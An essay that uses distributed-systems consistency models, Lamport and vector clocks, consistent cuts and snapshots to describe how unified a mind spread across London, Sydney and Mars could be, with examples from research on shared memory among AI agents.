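# Consistency models as a vocabulary for degrees of unity in a mind

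## What a consistency model is, and how it could describe a mind

A consistency model is a rule about data that a system keeps in more than one place. It determines which results the system may give when its parts read and change the data, and so how far the copies may disagree. Engineers devised these rules for multiprocessor chips, databases and worldwide storage services, where a copy in one city cannot reflect a change made in another until a message arrives. *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* (Viotti and Vukolić, 2015) surveys more than 50 of them.

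A mind spread over distant machines would face the same difficulty. Some part of it would nearly always be working from a belief or plan that another part had already replaced. It isn't obvious whether to call this one mind or several, and a choice between the two may be too coarse. Consistency models might provide more precise descriptions, because they already define exactly how much disagreement a system allows, and what kind.

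### One belief in three places

Suppose a mind has hardware in London, in Sydney and on Mars. A signal in optical fibre takes about 85 milliseconds to get from London to Sydney. The delay to Mars changes as the planets move, but this example fixes it at 10 minutes. Each location is a site, a place where part of the mind stores state and can act without contacting the others. Each site stores its own copy, called a replica, of the belief that a certain bridge is open.

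An operation is either a read, which consults an item, or a write, which changes it. Operations take time, so each has a start and an end. A history is the record of which operations each site performed and what each returned. Suppose that the bridge closes at noon and London finds out first:

| Site | Operation | Start | End | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | write "closed" | 12:00:00.000 | 12:00:00.010 | none |
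| Sydney | read | 12:00:00.050 | 12:00:00.051 | open |
| Sydney | read | 12:00:01.000 | 12:00:01.001 | closed |
| Mars | read | 12:04:00.000 | 12:04:00.001 | open |
| Mars | read | 12:11:00.000 | 12:11:00.001 | closed |

The times come from an ideal clock that no site can read. Viotti and Vukolić use such a clock only to describe a run after it is over. The history omits the messages between the sites and the machinery that sent them.

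Jepsen's *Consistency Models*, a reference guide from a project that tests distributed databases, defines a consistency model as a set of acceptable histories. Model A is stronger than model B if B allows every history that A allows, plus some others. Some pairs of models can't be ranked this way, because each allows a history that the other rules out.

Four models matter most for a spread-out mind. The strongest is linearizability, which requires the sites to behave as if they shared a single copy of the belief. Once London has finished writing "closed", no read that starts later, at any site, may return "open". The history above violates linearizability twice, at Sydney's first read and at Mars's read. To satisfy it, either London's write or Mars's read would have to wait minutes for signals to travel between Earth and Mars.

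Sequential consistency is weaker. It requires only a single order of operations that fits what every site read and keeps each site's own operations in sequence. The same history meets this requirement, because both "open" reads can be placed before London's write and both "closed" reads after it without reordering any site's own operations. That order contradicts the clock times, but no one could tell from the reads and writes alone.

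Causal consistency requires every replica to show causes before their effects, but lets replicas disagree about the order of unrelated writes. If Sydney reads that the bridge has closed and then writes "send the lorries through the tunnel", Mars cannot see the new route before it sees that the bridge has closed. But if London writes "closed" at the same moment as Sydney, acting on a different report, writes "one lane open", London may see its own write followed by Sydney's, while Sydney sees them in the opposite order.

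Eventual consistency guarantees that if writing stops and messages get through, all replicas come to hold the same value. Until then it allows almost any behaviour, and Mars may well receive the new route before the reason for it. But eventual consistency does forbid London and Sydney from keeping different final values for ever after seeing the two reports in opposite orders, which causal consistency allows. So it is slightly misleading to rank it as the weakest model, as people usually do.

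### Three meanings of "consistent"

Philosophers call a set of beliefs consistent when it contains no contradiction. Database engineers often mean instead that the stored data obey the application's own rules, for example that no two convoys have the same slot on the bridge. This is the C in ACID, a list of four properties that engineers traditionally expect of a database. The C in the CAP theorem, a result about what a system can preserve when its network fails, has a third meaning. *consistency alphabet soup* (2013), a blog post, describes it narrowly, as how a database orders the operations on a single item and makes them visible. Consistency models use the word in roughly this third sense, because they concern agreement among replicas.

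One of the three can be present without the others. At 12:04 London's replica reads "closed" and Mars's reads "open", yet neither site contradicts itself. The contradiction appears only when their beliefs are pooled into one set. Rocha (2025), in *Consensus, Inconsistency, Emergence*, makes a similar point about protocols by which separate processes settle on a common value. Any inconsistency in what the processes decide is visible only in the whole system, not in a single process.

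Conversely, a mind could satisfy the strongest consistency model and be thoroughly irrational. All three sites could apply every update in the right order and still store both "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open". They could also all store the same timetable that sends two convoys over the bridge at once.

Consistency models also don't settle whether London was right to change the belief. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents that handle images as well as text, makes the same distinction. It treats deciding whether new evidence should revise a belief as a question about managing memory, and leaves to systems engineers the problem of publishing the revision so that the system gets the same answer however it consults the belief.

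### From storage to mind

In the proposed translation, a belief is a stored value, and learning something is a write. Recall is a read, and deliberation is a series of reads that usually ends in a write. An intention is a write that other parts of the mind rely on. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) supports treating mental items this way, at least for artificial agents, by defining an agent's memory as stored state that one interprets as the agent's beliefs, experience, commitments and goals. There is serious doubt about whether a belief really is a stored value, but the translation is definite enough to work with.

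Because deliberation is slow, a site can act on stale information, meaning a value someone has already replaced, even if its replica was up to date when it began to think. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, models an agent's operation as three phases in which it reads, spends seconds or minutes generating a response, and writes. In Khan's example, one agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts to draft a flight reservation. While it drafts, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the 14th. There is one shared store and the agent read it correctly, so the error comes from the delay between reading and writing, not from distance.

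Intentions are harder still, because an intention rests on beliefs and can remain after they change. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes an agent that stores a shipping plan based on the current requirement. A cancellation then changes the requirement, but the stored plan stays the same. A second agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement, and ships the order anyway. Both of its copies are current, but the plan is still based on the old requirement.

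The paper reports 30 live workflows, each with five agents, in which one requirement was changed after the planning stage. An agent that checked only whether its own copies were current followed the outdated plan all 30 times. The paper's own system, PlanFence, stores a record of the inputs behind each plan and checks those inputs with whoever maintains them before anyone acts. It completed all 30 workflows correctly. In the example mind, this means that Mars needs to have the latest version of "send the convoy over the bridge" and to know which belief about the bridge that intention came from.

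### Delay measured in thoughts

Whether 85 milliseconds is a long time depends on how fast the sites think. If a site takes 10 milliseconds per reasoning step, it completes about 8 steps while a signal travels from London to Sydney, and 60,000 while one reaches Mars. London would complete 120,000 steps between sending a question to Mars and receiving the answer. With hardware ten times faster, all these step counts would be ten times larger, even over the same distances.

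The argument that faster minds are in effect farther apart is an old one on the forum LessWrong. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* expresses this distance as the ratio of communication delay to the basic step of thought, which it puts at about a millisecond for a brain. When news took months to cross a continent, the ratio was above a billion, and languages and cultures split. Today's delays of 200 to 300 milliseconds bring it down to the order of 100, and according to the post, cultures are converging again. A mind running a million times faster than a brain would raise the ratio to about 100 million, where it was before the telegraph. The history is loose, and cultures are not parts of a mind, but the ratio can be calculated for any two sites.

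Anders Sandberg applies the same ratio to single machines in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*. In a human brain, signal delays run from a few milliseconds to 100, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the ratio is between roughly 0.1 and 10. The link between London and Sydney, with a ratio of 8.5, is within that range. The ratio for Mars exceeds the top of the range by a factor of several thousand.

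Keith Henson concluded from such figures in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* that a mind cannot "be of one mind" when light delay keeps much of it unaware of the current situation. He calculated that people running a million times faster than now would all have to be within 300 metres of one another to hold a conversation with gaps of no more than two subjective seconds. Sandberg is less restrictive, suggesting that a larger system could consist of subsystems that each stay synchronized internally and communicate with one another on a slower timescale.

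Some LessWrong commenters objected that a fast AI could wait for distant replies. They are right, and engineers call this coordination, which means waiting for messages from other sites before completing an operation. London can always coordinate with Mars if it waits 120,000 steps of thought for each exchange. Another commenter complained that the post conflated delay with bandwidth. A channel with more bandwidth would carry more beliefs per second, but the first would still take 10 minutes to arrive. So the delay determines how long London and Mars must wait to stay in agreement, but it does not by itself determine whether they belong to one mind.

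### Acting as one and experiencing as one

"One mind" can mean at least two things. Unity of agency is the degree to which a system's parts act as one agent with one set of aims and plans. Unity of experience is the degree to which experiences belong to one conscious whole. A well-run shipping company has a lot of unity of agency, but hardly anyone thinks it has a single stream of experience.

The commenter who raised bandwidth also distinguished agency from experience. On some theories, consciousness is essentially serial, so delay matters a great deal to it. The commenter therefore thought that someone might build a mind with hardware on both Earth and the moons of Jupiter, but probably not a consciousness divided that way. This conclusion depends entirely on those theories, but it shows that an answer about agency need not carry over to experience.

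Consistency models bear most directly on agency, because they concern what a site gets back when it reads data, and so what information it can act on. Even for agency, agreement among replicas is not enough. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that is notified that its approval has been revoked but completes the order anyway. All the stored records may be correct and agree with one another, yet the agent has not acted on the information the system had.

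The paper also tests how much the records reveal, using 398 pairs of agent runs in which human judges had found that one run fulfilled its duty and the other violated it. Deleting one kind of evidence, such as whether the right agent received a message, made the two runs look identical in 328 of the pairs. Similarly, a mind's replicas could all match even if some of its parts don't use them.

### Where the idea comes from

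The most technical work concerns AI agents that share a memory. In *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, Yu, Ni and colleagues (March 2026) pointed out that chip designers have a precise hierarchy of models for when one processor's writes become visible to others. They wrote that nobody had formally defined an equivalent for memory shared among agents built on large language models. They divided the task into specifying when and in what order an agent's writes become visible, and specifying how a reader should reconcile items that conflict or are out of date. They expected both parts to be harder than in hardware because the items range from evidence to plans, agents seldom declare which items depend on which, and two entries can conflict in meaning even when they are stored in different locations.

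Others soon began to fill the gap. In May, *S-Bus* (2026) applied guarantees from older database research, such as the guarantee that a reader always sees its own earlier writes. In one test, four agents wrote to the same entry at once under a last-write-wins rule, and some of their work was silently lost in all 20 trials. In June, Khan followed with a five-level hierarchy and machine-checked proofs. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls this the first formal hierarchy for such systems.

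Khan's levels differ in which errors they prevent, such as the trip-date error. The proofs assume that a language model always produces the same output for the same input. Khan's main model also has a single store, and disagreement between replicas, as with London and Mars, is treated separately. A later paper, *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory* (November 2026), reports that after a failed update, the content derived from a source can be internally consistent even though the system never finished publishing the update.

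All of these papers are about several agents that share a memory. Two earlier and much less formal pieces go further and treat the sites as parts of one mind. One is *thinking about parallel computing for thinking*, a 2024 essay by Steven Jones, writing as scijones. Jones trained in the research group behind Soar, a long-running academic attempt to build the components of general intelligence in software. Soar runs largely on a single processor core, and Jones asks whether a mind embodied in a swarm would meet the same bottleneck.

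Jones makes eventual consistency a condition for calling the swarm one mind. A swarm that lacks it is only a complex system, which Jones excludes by definition rather than by argument. Under this condition, the swarm could splinter and keep acting quickly, provided that some later repair brought every part to agree on a sequence of events. Jones's condition is stronger than eventual consistency, because eventually consistent replicas can end up holding the same value without agreeing on the order in which anything happened.

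The other piece is a comment by Maxwell Clarke on John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Against Time in Agent Models* (johnswentworth, 2022). Clarke suggests thinking about minds in terms of the conditions they could maintain under eventual or causal consistency. Clarke also thinks it is important that minds, and methods for aligning AI, work under causal consistency, because it is the strongest level replicas can maintain when messages are delayed or lost. However, Clarke doubts that low-level reality contains anything like reads and writes. Wentworth's post is about something more basic than storage, which is that events in an agent made of separated parts have only a partial order rather than a single timeline.

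## Ordering thoughts without a shared clock

The partial order in Wentworth's post dates from 1978, when the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined it in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* for machines that communicate by messages and may have no accurate clocks. Lamport counted a system as distributed if its messages take a noticeable time compared with the interval between events at one machine. A mind with 10-millisecond reasoning steps would count as distributed if it were split between London and Sydney.

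### Happened-before

Lamport's model treats each site as a sequence of events, which include sending and receiving messages. An event *a* happened before an event *b* in three cases:

1. *a* and *b* occur at the same site, and *a* comes first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
3. *a* happened before some other event that happened before *b*.

Two events have no order, and are called concurrent, if neither happened before the other. The word is slightly misleading, because concurrent events can be hours apart.

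The table below adds messages to the story of the closed bridge. Its times come from the same ideal clock as before. The last two columns come from two kinds of logical clock, explained below.

| Event | Time | What happens | Lamport clock | Vector clock [London, Sydney, Mars] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 12:00:00.010 | London finishes writing "closed" and sends the news to Sydney and Mars | 1 | [1, 0, 0] |
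| S1 | 12:00:00.050 | Sydney reads "open" | 1 | [0, 1, 0] |
| S2 | 12:00:00.095 | Sydney receives London's news | 2 | [1, 2, 0] |
| S3 | 12:00:02.000 | Sydney sends Mars a new route through the tunnel | 3 | [1, 3, 0] |
| M1 | 12:04:00.000 | Mars reads "open" and approves a convoy | 1 | [0, 0, 1] |
| L2 | 12:05:00.000 | London writes that repairs will take two days | 2 | [2, 0, 0] |
| M2 | 12:10:00.010 | Mars receives London's news | 2 | [1, 0, 2] |
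| M3 | 12:10:02.000 | Mars receives Sydney's route | 4 | [1, 3, 3] |

L1 happened before M3, because messages went from London to Sydney and then from Sydney to Mars. M1 is concurrent with L1, even though it comes four minutes later, because news of L1 has not yet reached Mars.

Happened-before concerns possible influence, so L1 would still have happened before everything Sydney did after receiving London's message, even if Sydney ignored it. The relation can miss influence that travels outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The computers have no record of the call, so they may order the second request before the first.

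A mind that acts in the world would constantly face this problem. The London site might have someone put up a "closed" sign at the bridge, and the Sydney site might see it through a camera, with no message passing between them. Lamport proposed either giving the system the missing information or giving the sites physical clocks that agree closely enough.

Ordering events also requires deciding what counts as one event. Smith (1993), in *A Theory of Distributed Time*, calls the choice essentially arbitrary, since a machine instruction is a bundle of smaller physical events. In a mind, a long thought may be too large to treat as one event. If processes in London and Sydney each deliberate for an hour and exchange drafts throughout, each deliberation influences the other, so neither came first and they are not concurrent. The happened-before relation can order only the smaller steps within them.

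### Lamport clocks

A Lamport clock is a counter at each site. The site advances its counter at every event and attaches the current number to each message it sends. When a message arrives, the receiving site moves its counter past both its own last number and the number on the message. M3 gets a 4 because Mars's last number was 2 and Sydney's message carried a 3.

These rules guarantee that if one event happened before another, it has the lower number. But we can't tell from the numbers alone whether an event with a lower number happened before the other or is concurrent with it. For example, L1 and M1 both have the number 1, and S3 has the number 3. L1 happened before S3, but M1 is concurrent with S3.

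No other way of assigning each event a single number would help. Lamport pointed out that if a lower number always meant that an event happened before another, concurrent events would have to share a number. M1 would then have the same number as both L1 and L2, since it is concurrent with each. But L1 happened before L2, so their numbers must differ.

The sites can still use the numbers to put all the events into one agreed sequence. They sort events by number and break ties by a fixed rule, such as London before Sydney before Mars. This sequence never puts an effect before its cause, but it is partly arbitrary. Here it puts L2 ahead of S2, although L2 came almost five minutes later by the ideal clock.

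Lamport showed that if every site carries out the same commands in this sequence, they all go through the same states. But a site can execute a command only after it has received every command with an equal or lower number from all the other sites. London would often have to wait for messages from Mars before it acted, and if Mars stopped sending them, the whole mind would stop.

### Vector clocks

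A vector clock keeps a list of counters, one for each site. Smith credits Fidge (1988) and Mattern (1989) with building them. Schwarz and Mattern (1994) write in *Detecting causal relationships in distributed computations* that several people invented the idea independently, and that versions of it had appeared in database research in the early 1980s.

Every site in the example starts with [0, 0, 0]. A site adds one to its own entry at each event, including sending or receiving a message. It attaches the updated vector to each message it sends. When it receives a message, it updates its own entry, then compares its vector with the message's and keeps the larger number in each position. Just before M3, Mars has [1, 0, 2]. At M3, it raises its own entry to get [1, 0, 3], combines this with the [1, 3, 0] on Sydney's message, and ends with [1, 3, 3].

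Event *a* happened before event *b* if their vectors differ and no entry in *a*'s vector exceeds the matching entry in *b*'s. The events are concurrent if each vector has an entry larger than the matching entry in the other. L1, with [1, 0, 0], happened before S3, with [1, 3, 0]. M1, with [0, 0, 1], is concurrent with S3 because its Mars entry is larger but its London and Sydney entries are smaller.

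Schwarz and Mattern prove that this test is exact. An event's causal history is the event together with everything that happened before it. Each entry in the event's vector counts the events in that history from one site. A site's events form a sequence, so the count identifies them. For example, a 3 in Sydney's place can only mean S1, S2 and S3. If *a* happened before *b*, then *b*'s history contains all of *a*'s and more, so its vector is larger. Conversely, if *b*'s vector is at least as large as *a*'s in every entry, then *b*'s history contains all of *a*'s, including *a* itself.

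For a mind, the vector records how much each site could know about the others. When Mars hears of the closure (event M2), its vector shows that one event in London and none in Sydney could have influenced it. The vector doesn't show whether Mars understood the news or still remembers it.

### The cost of exact records

The vector needs an entry for every site, and a much smaller substitute is unlikely to work. Charron-Bost (1990), in *Concerning the size of clocks*, proved that a clock able to detect concurrency among any *n* processes must use a partial order of dimension at least *n*. A partial order's dimension is the smallest number of complete sequences that together reproduce it, meaning that one event precedes another in the partial order exactly when it does so in every sequence.

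Charron-Bost describes a way to pack a vector's *n* entries into a single number, so a timestamp does not have to contain *n* separate numbers. Each site gets a prime, here 2 for London, 3 for Sydney and 5 for Mars. The timestamp is the product of these primes, each raised to the power of its site's entry. S3 becomes 2 × 3³ = 54, and M3 becomes 2 × 3³ × 5³ = 6,750. Since 54 divides 6,750 exactly, S3 happened before M3. M1 becomes 5, and neither 5 nor 54 divides the other, so M1 and S3 are concurrent.

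The trick saves nothing in practice because the single number soon becomes enormous. Schwarz and Mattern considered it an open problem to prove how much information a timestamp must contain. A later blog post, *Causality Is Expensive (and What To Do About It)*, reported that nobody had improved on vectors in the 23 years after Charron-Bost's result.

A mind with a million sites would therefore attach a million counters to every message, or 8 megabytes if each counter takes 8 bytes. Each separate sequence of events needs its own counter, so if London runs a thousand processors in parallel, it needs a thousand counters rather than one.

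A site doesn't have to send a full vector with every message. It can send only the entries that have changed since its last message to the same recipient, which works well when most pairs of sites seldom talk, provided messages arrive in order. Or it can attach a single number and leave someone to reconstruct the vectors later from complete logs. A mind that used this second method could work out afterwards which thoughts might have influenced which, but probably not while it was thinking them.

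### The comparison with relativity

In a later note on *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), Lamport traced the idea to special relativity. All observers agree on which of two events came first if light could have travelled from one to the other. If the events are too far apart for that, observers moving at different speeds can disagree without any of them being wrong.

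Borrill (2026), in *Why Synchronized Time is a Fiction*, gives the standard formula. Suppose that one observer measures a time Δ*t* and a distance Δ*x* between two events. An observer moving at speed *v* relative to the first measures the time between them as

Δ*t*′ = γ(Δ*t* − *v*Δ*x*/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light and γ is a positive number that depends on *v*. London's write (L1) and Mars's approval of the convoy (M1) are about 4 minutes apart in time and 10 light-minutes apart in space. The sign of Δ*t*′ changes when *v* exceeds 4/10 of the speed of light. So a traveller going from Earth towards Mars faster than that would find that Mars approved the convoy before London changed its belief.

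The partial order in relativity has much the same structure as Lamport's, but it orders more pairs of events because it is based on every signal that sites could have sent. Lamport used only the messages they did send, because he thought one should be able to judge whether a system worked correctly without knowing what else might have happened in it.

S3 and L2 show the difference. They are concurrent because Sydney sent the new route only to Mars. But L2 came almost five minutes later, and light takes less than a tenth of a second to travel from Sydney to London. Every observer would agree that S3 came first, even though the vectors don't show it. A lot of the concurrency in a spread-out mind would be of this kind, and the sites could remove it by sending more messages.

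Sites at rest relative to each other can also agree on what time it is. Einstein's method is to send a light signal, have the other site reflect it, and assume that it arrived halfway through the round trip. If London sends a signal to Mars at 12:00 and gets it back at 12:20, Mars's clock should have read 12:10 when the signal arrived. That is correct only if light takes equally long in both directions, which no one can test without already having synchronized clocks at both ends. Borrill concludes that treating global time as a physical quantity is a mistake.

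Even so, a convention is enough for most purposes. GPS satellite clocks need a correction of about 38 microseconds a day to stay in step with an agreed time, and with that correction navigation works. Earth and Mars move slowly relative to each other compared with light. At 30 kilometres a second, roughly Earth's orbital speed, the formula changes the time between events 10 light-minutes apart by only 0.06 seconds, or 6 reasoning steps. The example mind could therefore agree on a clock with almost no trouble. Its main difficulty is that the part in London cannot know at 12:04 what the part on Mars is doing at that moment.

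Relativity does not undermine the engineers' methods either. Dartmouth's *Coordinating Computers In a Relativistic Universe* (2025) describes a proof by the computer scientist Siddhartha Jayanti that if an algorithm is provably correct when everyone shares one time, observers in relative motion will also agree that it is correct, though they may disagree about why. But *Light Cone Consistency* (2026) argues that no single observer can see a shared real-time order, so a system that needs one must add something to create it.

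*Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026) criticizes Lamport for still assuming that all the events in a system form one well-defined graph of causes with no loops. One of Wentworth's commenters likewise noted that the picture fails if spacetime contains paths that return to their own past. The assumption seems safe for machines that exchange ordinary messages, because a loop would require a message to arrive before anyone sent it.

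### "What does this mind believe now?"

The state of the whole mind at a given moment is what London, Sydney and Mars each believe at that moment. Without a shared clock, a consistent cut can take the place of the moment. A consistent cut is a set of events that also contains everything that happened before any event in it. If the cut includes Mars receiving the news, it must also include London sending it. The state at the cut consists of each site's state just after its last event in the set.

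The eight events in the table have 30 consistent cuts. There are 48 ways to choose how far each site has got, but 18 include a message's receipt without its sending. One consistent cut contains only L1 and S1, so London believes "closed" while Sydney and Mars believe "open". Another contains L1, M1 and M2, so only Sydney still believes "open". The vectors allow this cut, even though Sydney was never the only site believing "open" by the ideal clock, because it heard the news almost ten minutes before Mars.

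Schwarz and Mattern imagine observers who receive reports of events one at a time, with causes always before effects. Each observer sees the system pass through a sequence of consistent cuts, but different observers can see different sequences. One might conclude that Sydney was once the last site to believe "open", and another that it never was. Schwarz and Mattern say that neither observation is correct.

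They recommend two qualifiers from Cooper and Marzullo. A condition possibly held if at least one valid observation includes it, and definitely held if every valid observation does. Sydney was possibly the last to believe "open". But there was definitely a time when London believed "closed" and Mars believed "open", because Mars could not get the news until London had sent it. All observers agree that this mind was once divided about the bridge, even if they disagree about which site was the last to find out.

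Such checks can take a lot of computation, since the number of cuts may grow exponentially with the number of sites. They are easier for conditions that stay true once they become true, such as "Mars has heard about the closure", because every observer eventually finds the same answer. Most beliefs aren't like that, since a mind can change them back.

In 1985 Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, gave a method for recording a consistent cut while the system keeps running. They compared the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, when no single photograph can hold the whole scene and nobody can make the birds stay still. It works as follows:

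1. Any site can start. It records its own state, then sends a marker to every other site before it sends anything else.
2. A site that receives its first marker records its own state and sends markers in the same way.
3. Each site also records any messages that reach it from another site after it has recorded its own state but before that site's marker arrives. These messages were in transit.

If messages arrive in the order sites send them, no site can record an effect whose cause is missing, because any message a site sends after recording its own state arrives after the marker.

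Suppose London starts a snapshot at noon, 10 milliseconds before it finishes writing "closed". Its markers reach Sydney and Mars 10 milliseconds ahead of the news. In the snapshot, all three sites believe "open" and Mars has approved a convoy. The mind was never in this state by the ideal clock, because London had believed "closed" for four minutes when Mars approved the convoy.

The snapshot is still meaningful. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could have gone from its state at the start to the recorded state, and from there to its state at the end. The proof repeatedly swaps neighbouring events at different sites when neither caused the other. This preserves the order of events at each site and eventually puts all the events in the snapshot before all the events outside it. In the example, Mars's approval moves ahead of London's write, a change that can't be detected at any site.

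Mars's marker does not reach London until 12:20. London gets a state that the mind could have passed through during those 20 minutes.

The sites could instead agree to define "now" by a clock convention and later compare what each believed at 12:04. That would be another legitimate cut, with no special status under happened-before. It might not satisfy someone who thinks a conscious moment needs an objective instant, but it would clearly answer a question about beliefs that has no single answer until a cut is chosen.

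### Agents as graphs of events

Many theories of agency assume that an agent always has a current state, and that at each tick of a clock it observes something, updates that state and acts. Wentworth argues that this is the wrong model for an agent made of separated parts. The alternative is a graph with no loops, in which each node is a small local computation and arrows run from each computation to those that use its result. The agent is a region of this graph. Its boundary is roughly a Markov blanket, a set of nodes that screens off one part of the graph from the rest, though Wentworth says this is not quite right.

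In Wentworth's example, two programs share a database and a cache, which keeps a separate record of the latest value. The first program changes the database from "foo" to "bar" and then writes "bar" to the cache. The second reads the database and copies the value to the cache. If the second program reads "foo" just before the change but writes to the cache last, the cache ends up with "foo" and the database with "bar".

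Wentworth then proves that the programs do not fit one timeline, with the same argument Lamport makes against single numbers. Nothing guarantees that the first program's write to the database comes before or after the second program's read, so a timeline can at best put the two at the same time. The same is true of the first program's write to the cache. But the first program always writes to the database before it writes to the cache, so both writes can't be simultaneous with the read.

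Despite this proof, any particular run of the programs fits at least one timeline, and usually several. Schwarz and Mattern note that the order common to all these timelines is exactly the happened-before relation. So one can model a spread-out mind as a state that changes step by step, but only by adding an order that the mind's own messages don't contain. Conclusions that depend on the added order are suspect.

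One commenter objected that Wentworth's graph cannot be an ordinary causal model, as the post claims. In such a model, a node's value depends only on its parents' values and on random noise that is independent of everything else. In the example, the result depends on which program reaches the cache last, and the usual model does not represent timing. The commenter later added that they had probably misread the post, and that Wentworth does intend a model with independent noise but does not propose a way to build one.

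Another comment suggests treating the database as one more participant with its own path through spacetime, which broadcasts its contents and changes them when instructions arrive. The signal delays then determine what each participant reads. This seems to me an adequate repair for any single run, but different delays produce different graphs.

 

A graph drawn afterwards can show which events in the example mind could have influenced which others, but predicting what the mind will do also requires a model of the delays.

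A further comment describes a result that fits no single timeline, even in retrospect. Two programs each have a variable that starts at 0. Each program sets its own variable to 1 and then reads the other's. On some hardware, they can both read 0. No single sequence of the four operations gives that result, because whichever program wrote second would then read the other's 1. A graph of events can represent this result, since neither write had reached the other program when it read.

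London and Sydney could do the same with intentions. Each site claims the last free slot on the bridge, checks its own replica for a rival claim and finds none, because the other site's message won't arrive for another 85 milliseconds.

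## Linearizability and sequential consistency: acting as if in one place

If London and Sydney both go ahead, two convoys meet on the bridge. A mind in one place that handled its operations one at a time could not make this mistake, because the first claim would already be on record when it handled the second. Linearizability and sequential consistency both rule out the mistake for a mind spread across several places.

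### The two definitions

A sequence of operations is legal if every item in it behaves as it would in one place. For a belief, each read must return the value from the most recent write before it, or the starting value if there was no earlier write.

A history is sequentially consistent if all its operations, with the values they returned, can be arranged in one legal sequence that keeps each site's operations in the order the site performed them. Lamport introduced this definition in *How to Make a Multiprocessor Computer That Correctly Executes Multiprocess Programs* (1979). He later recalled noticing that methods for synchronizing processors assumed that all the processors used the same word of memory, when each used its own copy.

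Linearizability has one more condition, which Herlihy and Wing set out in *Linearizability* (1990). An operation that ended before another began must come before it in the sequence, even if the two took place at different sites. Operations that overlap in time can go in either order. MIT's *6.5840 2025 Lecture 4* (2025) teaches an equivalent version, in which the results must be the same as if each whole operation had happened at a single instant between its start and its end.

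An operation that has started but not finished may or may not have taken effect. If London crashes halfway through writing "closed", Sydney may read either "closed" or "open". But once any site has read "closed", no read that starts later may return "open" unless someone writes "open" again.

The definitions also let the system choose the order of concurrent writes. If London writes "closed" while Sydney writes "one lane open", either write may come first, as long as every site sees the same order. Neither model permits the same write to take effect twice. Suppose London sends "closed" again because it never got a reply, and the second copy arrives after Sydney's update. If Mars read "closed", then "one lane open", then "closed" again, no legal sequence could produce those reads, because London wrote "closed" only once.

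### Seen from outside

Suppose London finishes writing "closed" and tells a haulier. The haulier phones a colleague in Sydney, who asks the Sydney site about the bridge. London's message to Sydney is stuck in a queue, so the site answers that the bridge is open.

Sequential consistency allows this answer because Sydney's read can come before London's write in the sequence. Linearizability forbids it, even if Sydney could not have known about the write.

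Whether a history is allowed also depends on who counts as a participant. If the same haulier had asked both sites, and the history included those questions as the haulier's own reads, the second answer would have violated sequential consistency too. The haulier would have read "closed" and then "open", and no legal sequence has those reads in that order. Sequential consistency still allows these answers when two hauliers each ask one site and then compare what they were told.

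Attiya and Welch, in *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability* (1994), use a technique called shifting that shows why the sites can't detect the difference. They take a run of the system and move everything at one site, including its clock, earlier or later by a fixed amount. Every site still gets the same messages and returns the same results at the same readings of its own clock. Only an observer with access to real time could tell the two runs apart.

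So if the sites interact only through the items they share, they cannot distinguish sequential consistency from linearizability. For a mind that nobody consults from outside, sequential consistency would be as good as a single memory. But that condition is hard to meet, because a shared customer gives the sites another channel, and so does a camera pointed at the bridge. A mind that deals with people in several cities would need linearizability to be sure of never giving them an answer it had already withdrawn elsewhere.

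Mars is an exception. To catch Mars out as the hauliers caught Sydney, someone would have to carry London's news there before London's own message arrived. That is impossible if the message leaves at once and travels at the speed of light. Mars's read of "open" at 12:04 still violates linearizability, but people could discover this only by comparing clock times afterwards.

### The two-variable test

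The rival claims on the bridge slot break both models. There are two items, London's claim and Sydney's claim, and both start as "none":

| Site | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| London | writes its own claim | reads Sydney's claim: none |
| Sydney | writes its own claim | reads London's claim: none |

No legal sequence gives this result, just as none lets the two programs both read 0. Whichever site wrote second would then have found the other's claim.

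Six sequences keep each site's operations in order. In four of them both sites see the rival claim, and in the other two only one does. Under either model, then, at least one site always detects the conflict. If both do, they may both withdraw and leave the slot empty, so the sites still need a rule for deciding who gets it.

### Checking one belief at a time

If we look only at London's claim, the history contains one write by London and one read by Sydney that returned "none". That is sequentially consistent, since the read can go first. Sydney's claim is also sequentially consistent by itself, for the same reason, but the two claims together are not.

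Linearizability does not have this problem. Suppose both sites write during the first millisecond after noon and read during the third. London's claim then fails by itself, because Sydney read "none" after London had finished writing. Changing the timing cannot make both items pass. For Sydney's claim to pass, London's read must have begun before Sydney's write ended. London finished its own write before beginning that read, and Sydney began its read only after its write ended. Sydney should therefore have seen London's claim, so London's claim fails.

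Herlihy and Wing proved that a history is linearizable if and only if the part of it that concerns each item is linearizable. The sequences for the separate items all follow the same clock, so they can always be combined without contradiction. Sequential consistency allows the events for each item to be reordered differently, and the resulting sequences may be incompatible.

An auditor judging how unified a mind is could test its beliefs for linearizability one at a time and list those that pass. The mind would act as if in one place with respect to everything on that list, however many other beliefs failed. The auditor couldn't make such a list for sequential consistency, because two beliefs can each pass the test alone but fail it together. So the auditor may be unable to tell whether the mind is unified about the bridge without examining its other beliefs. Builders face the same difficulty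 because, as Attiya and Welch note, they have to design all the sequentially consistent items together.

### Waiting for a majority

In 1995 Attiya, Bar-Noy and Dolev, in *Sharing Memory Robustly in Message-Passing Systems*, described a way to keep replicas linearizable even if some sites stop working. In the basic version, only one site can change each item. If London is in charge of the belief about the bridge, the method works like this:

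1. To write "closed", London gives the new value the next number in a sequence and sends it to every site. The write ends when a majority of sites, including London, have confirmed it.
2. To read, a site asks every site for its latest value, waits for a majority of answers and picks the value with the highest number.
3. Before returning that value, the reader sends it to every site and waits for a majority to confirm it.

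Any two majorities have at least one site in common, so the reader always gets a reply from a site that has the last completed write. The third step handles writes still under way. Without it, one reader might find a new value that had reached only one site, and a later reader might miss that site and return the old value.

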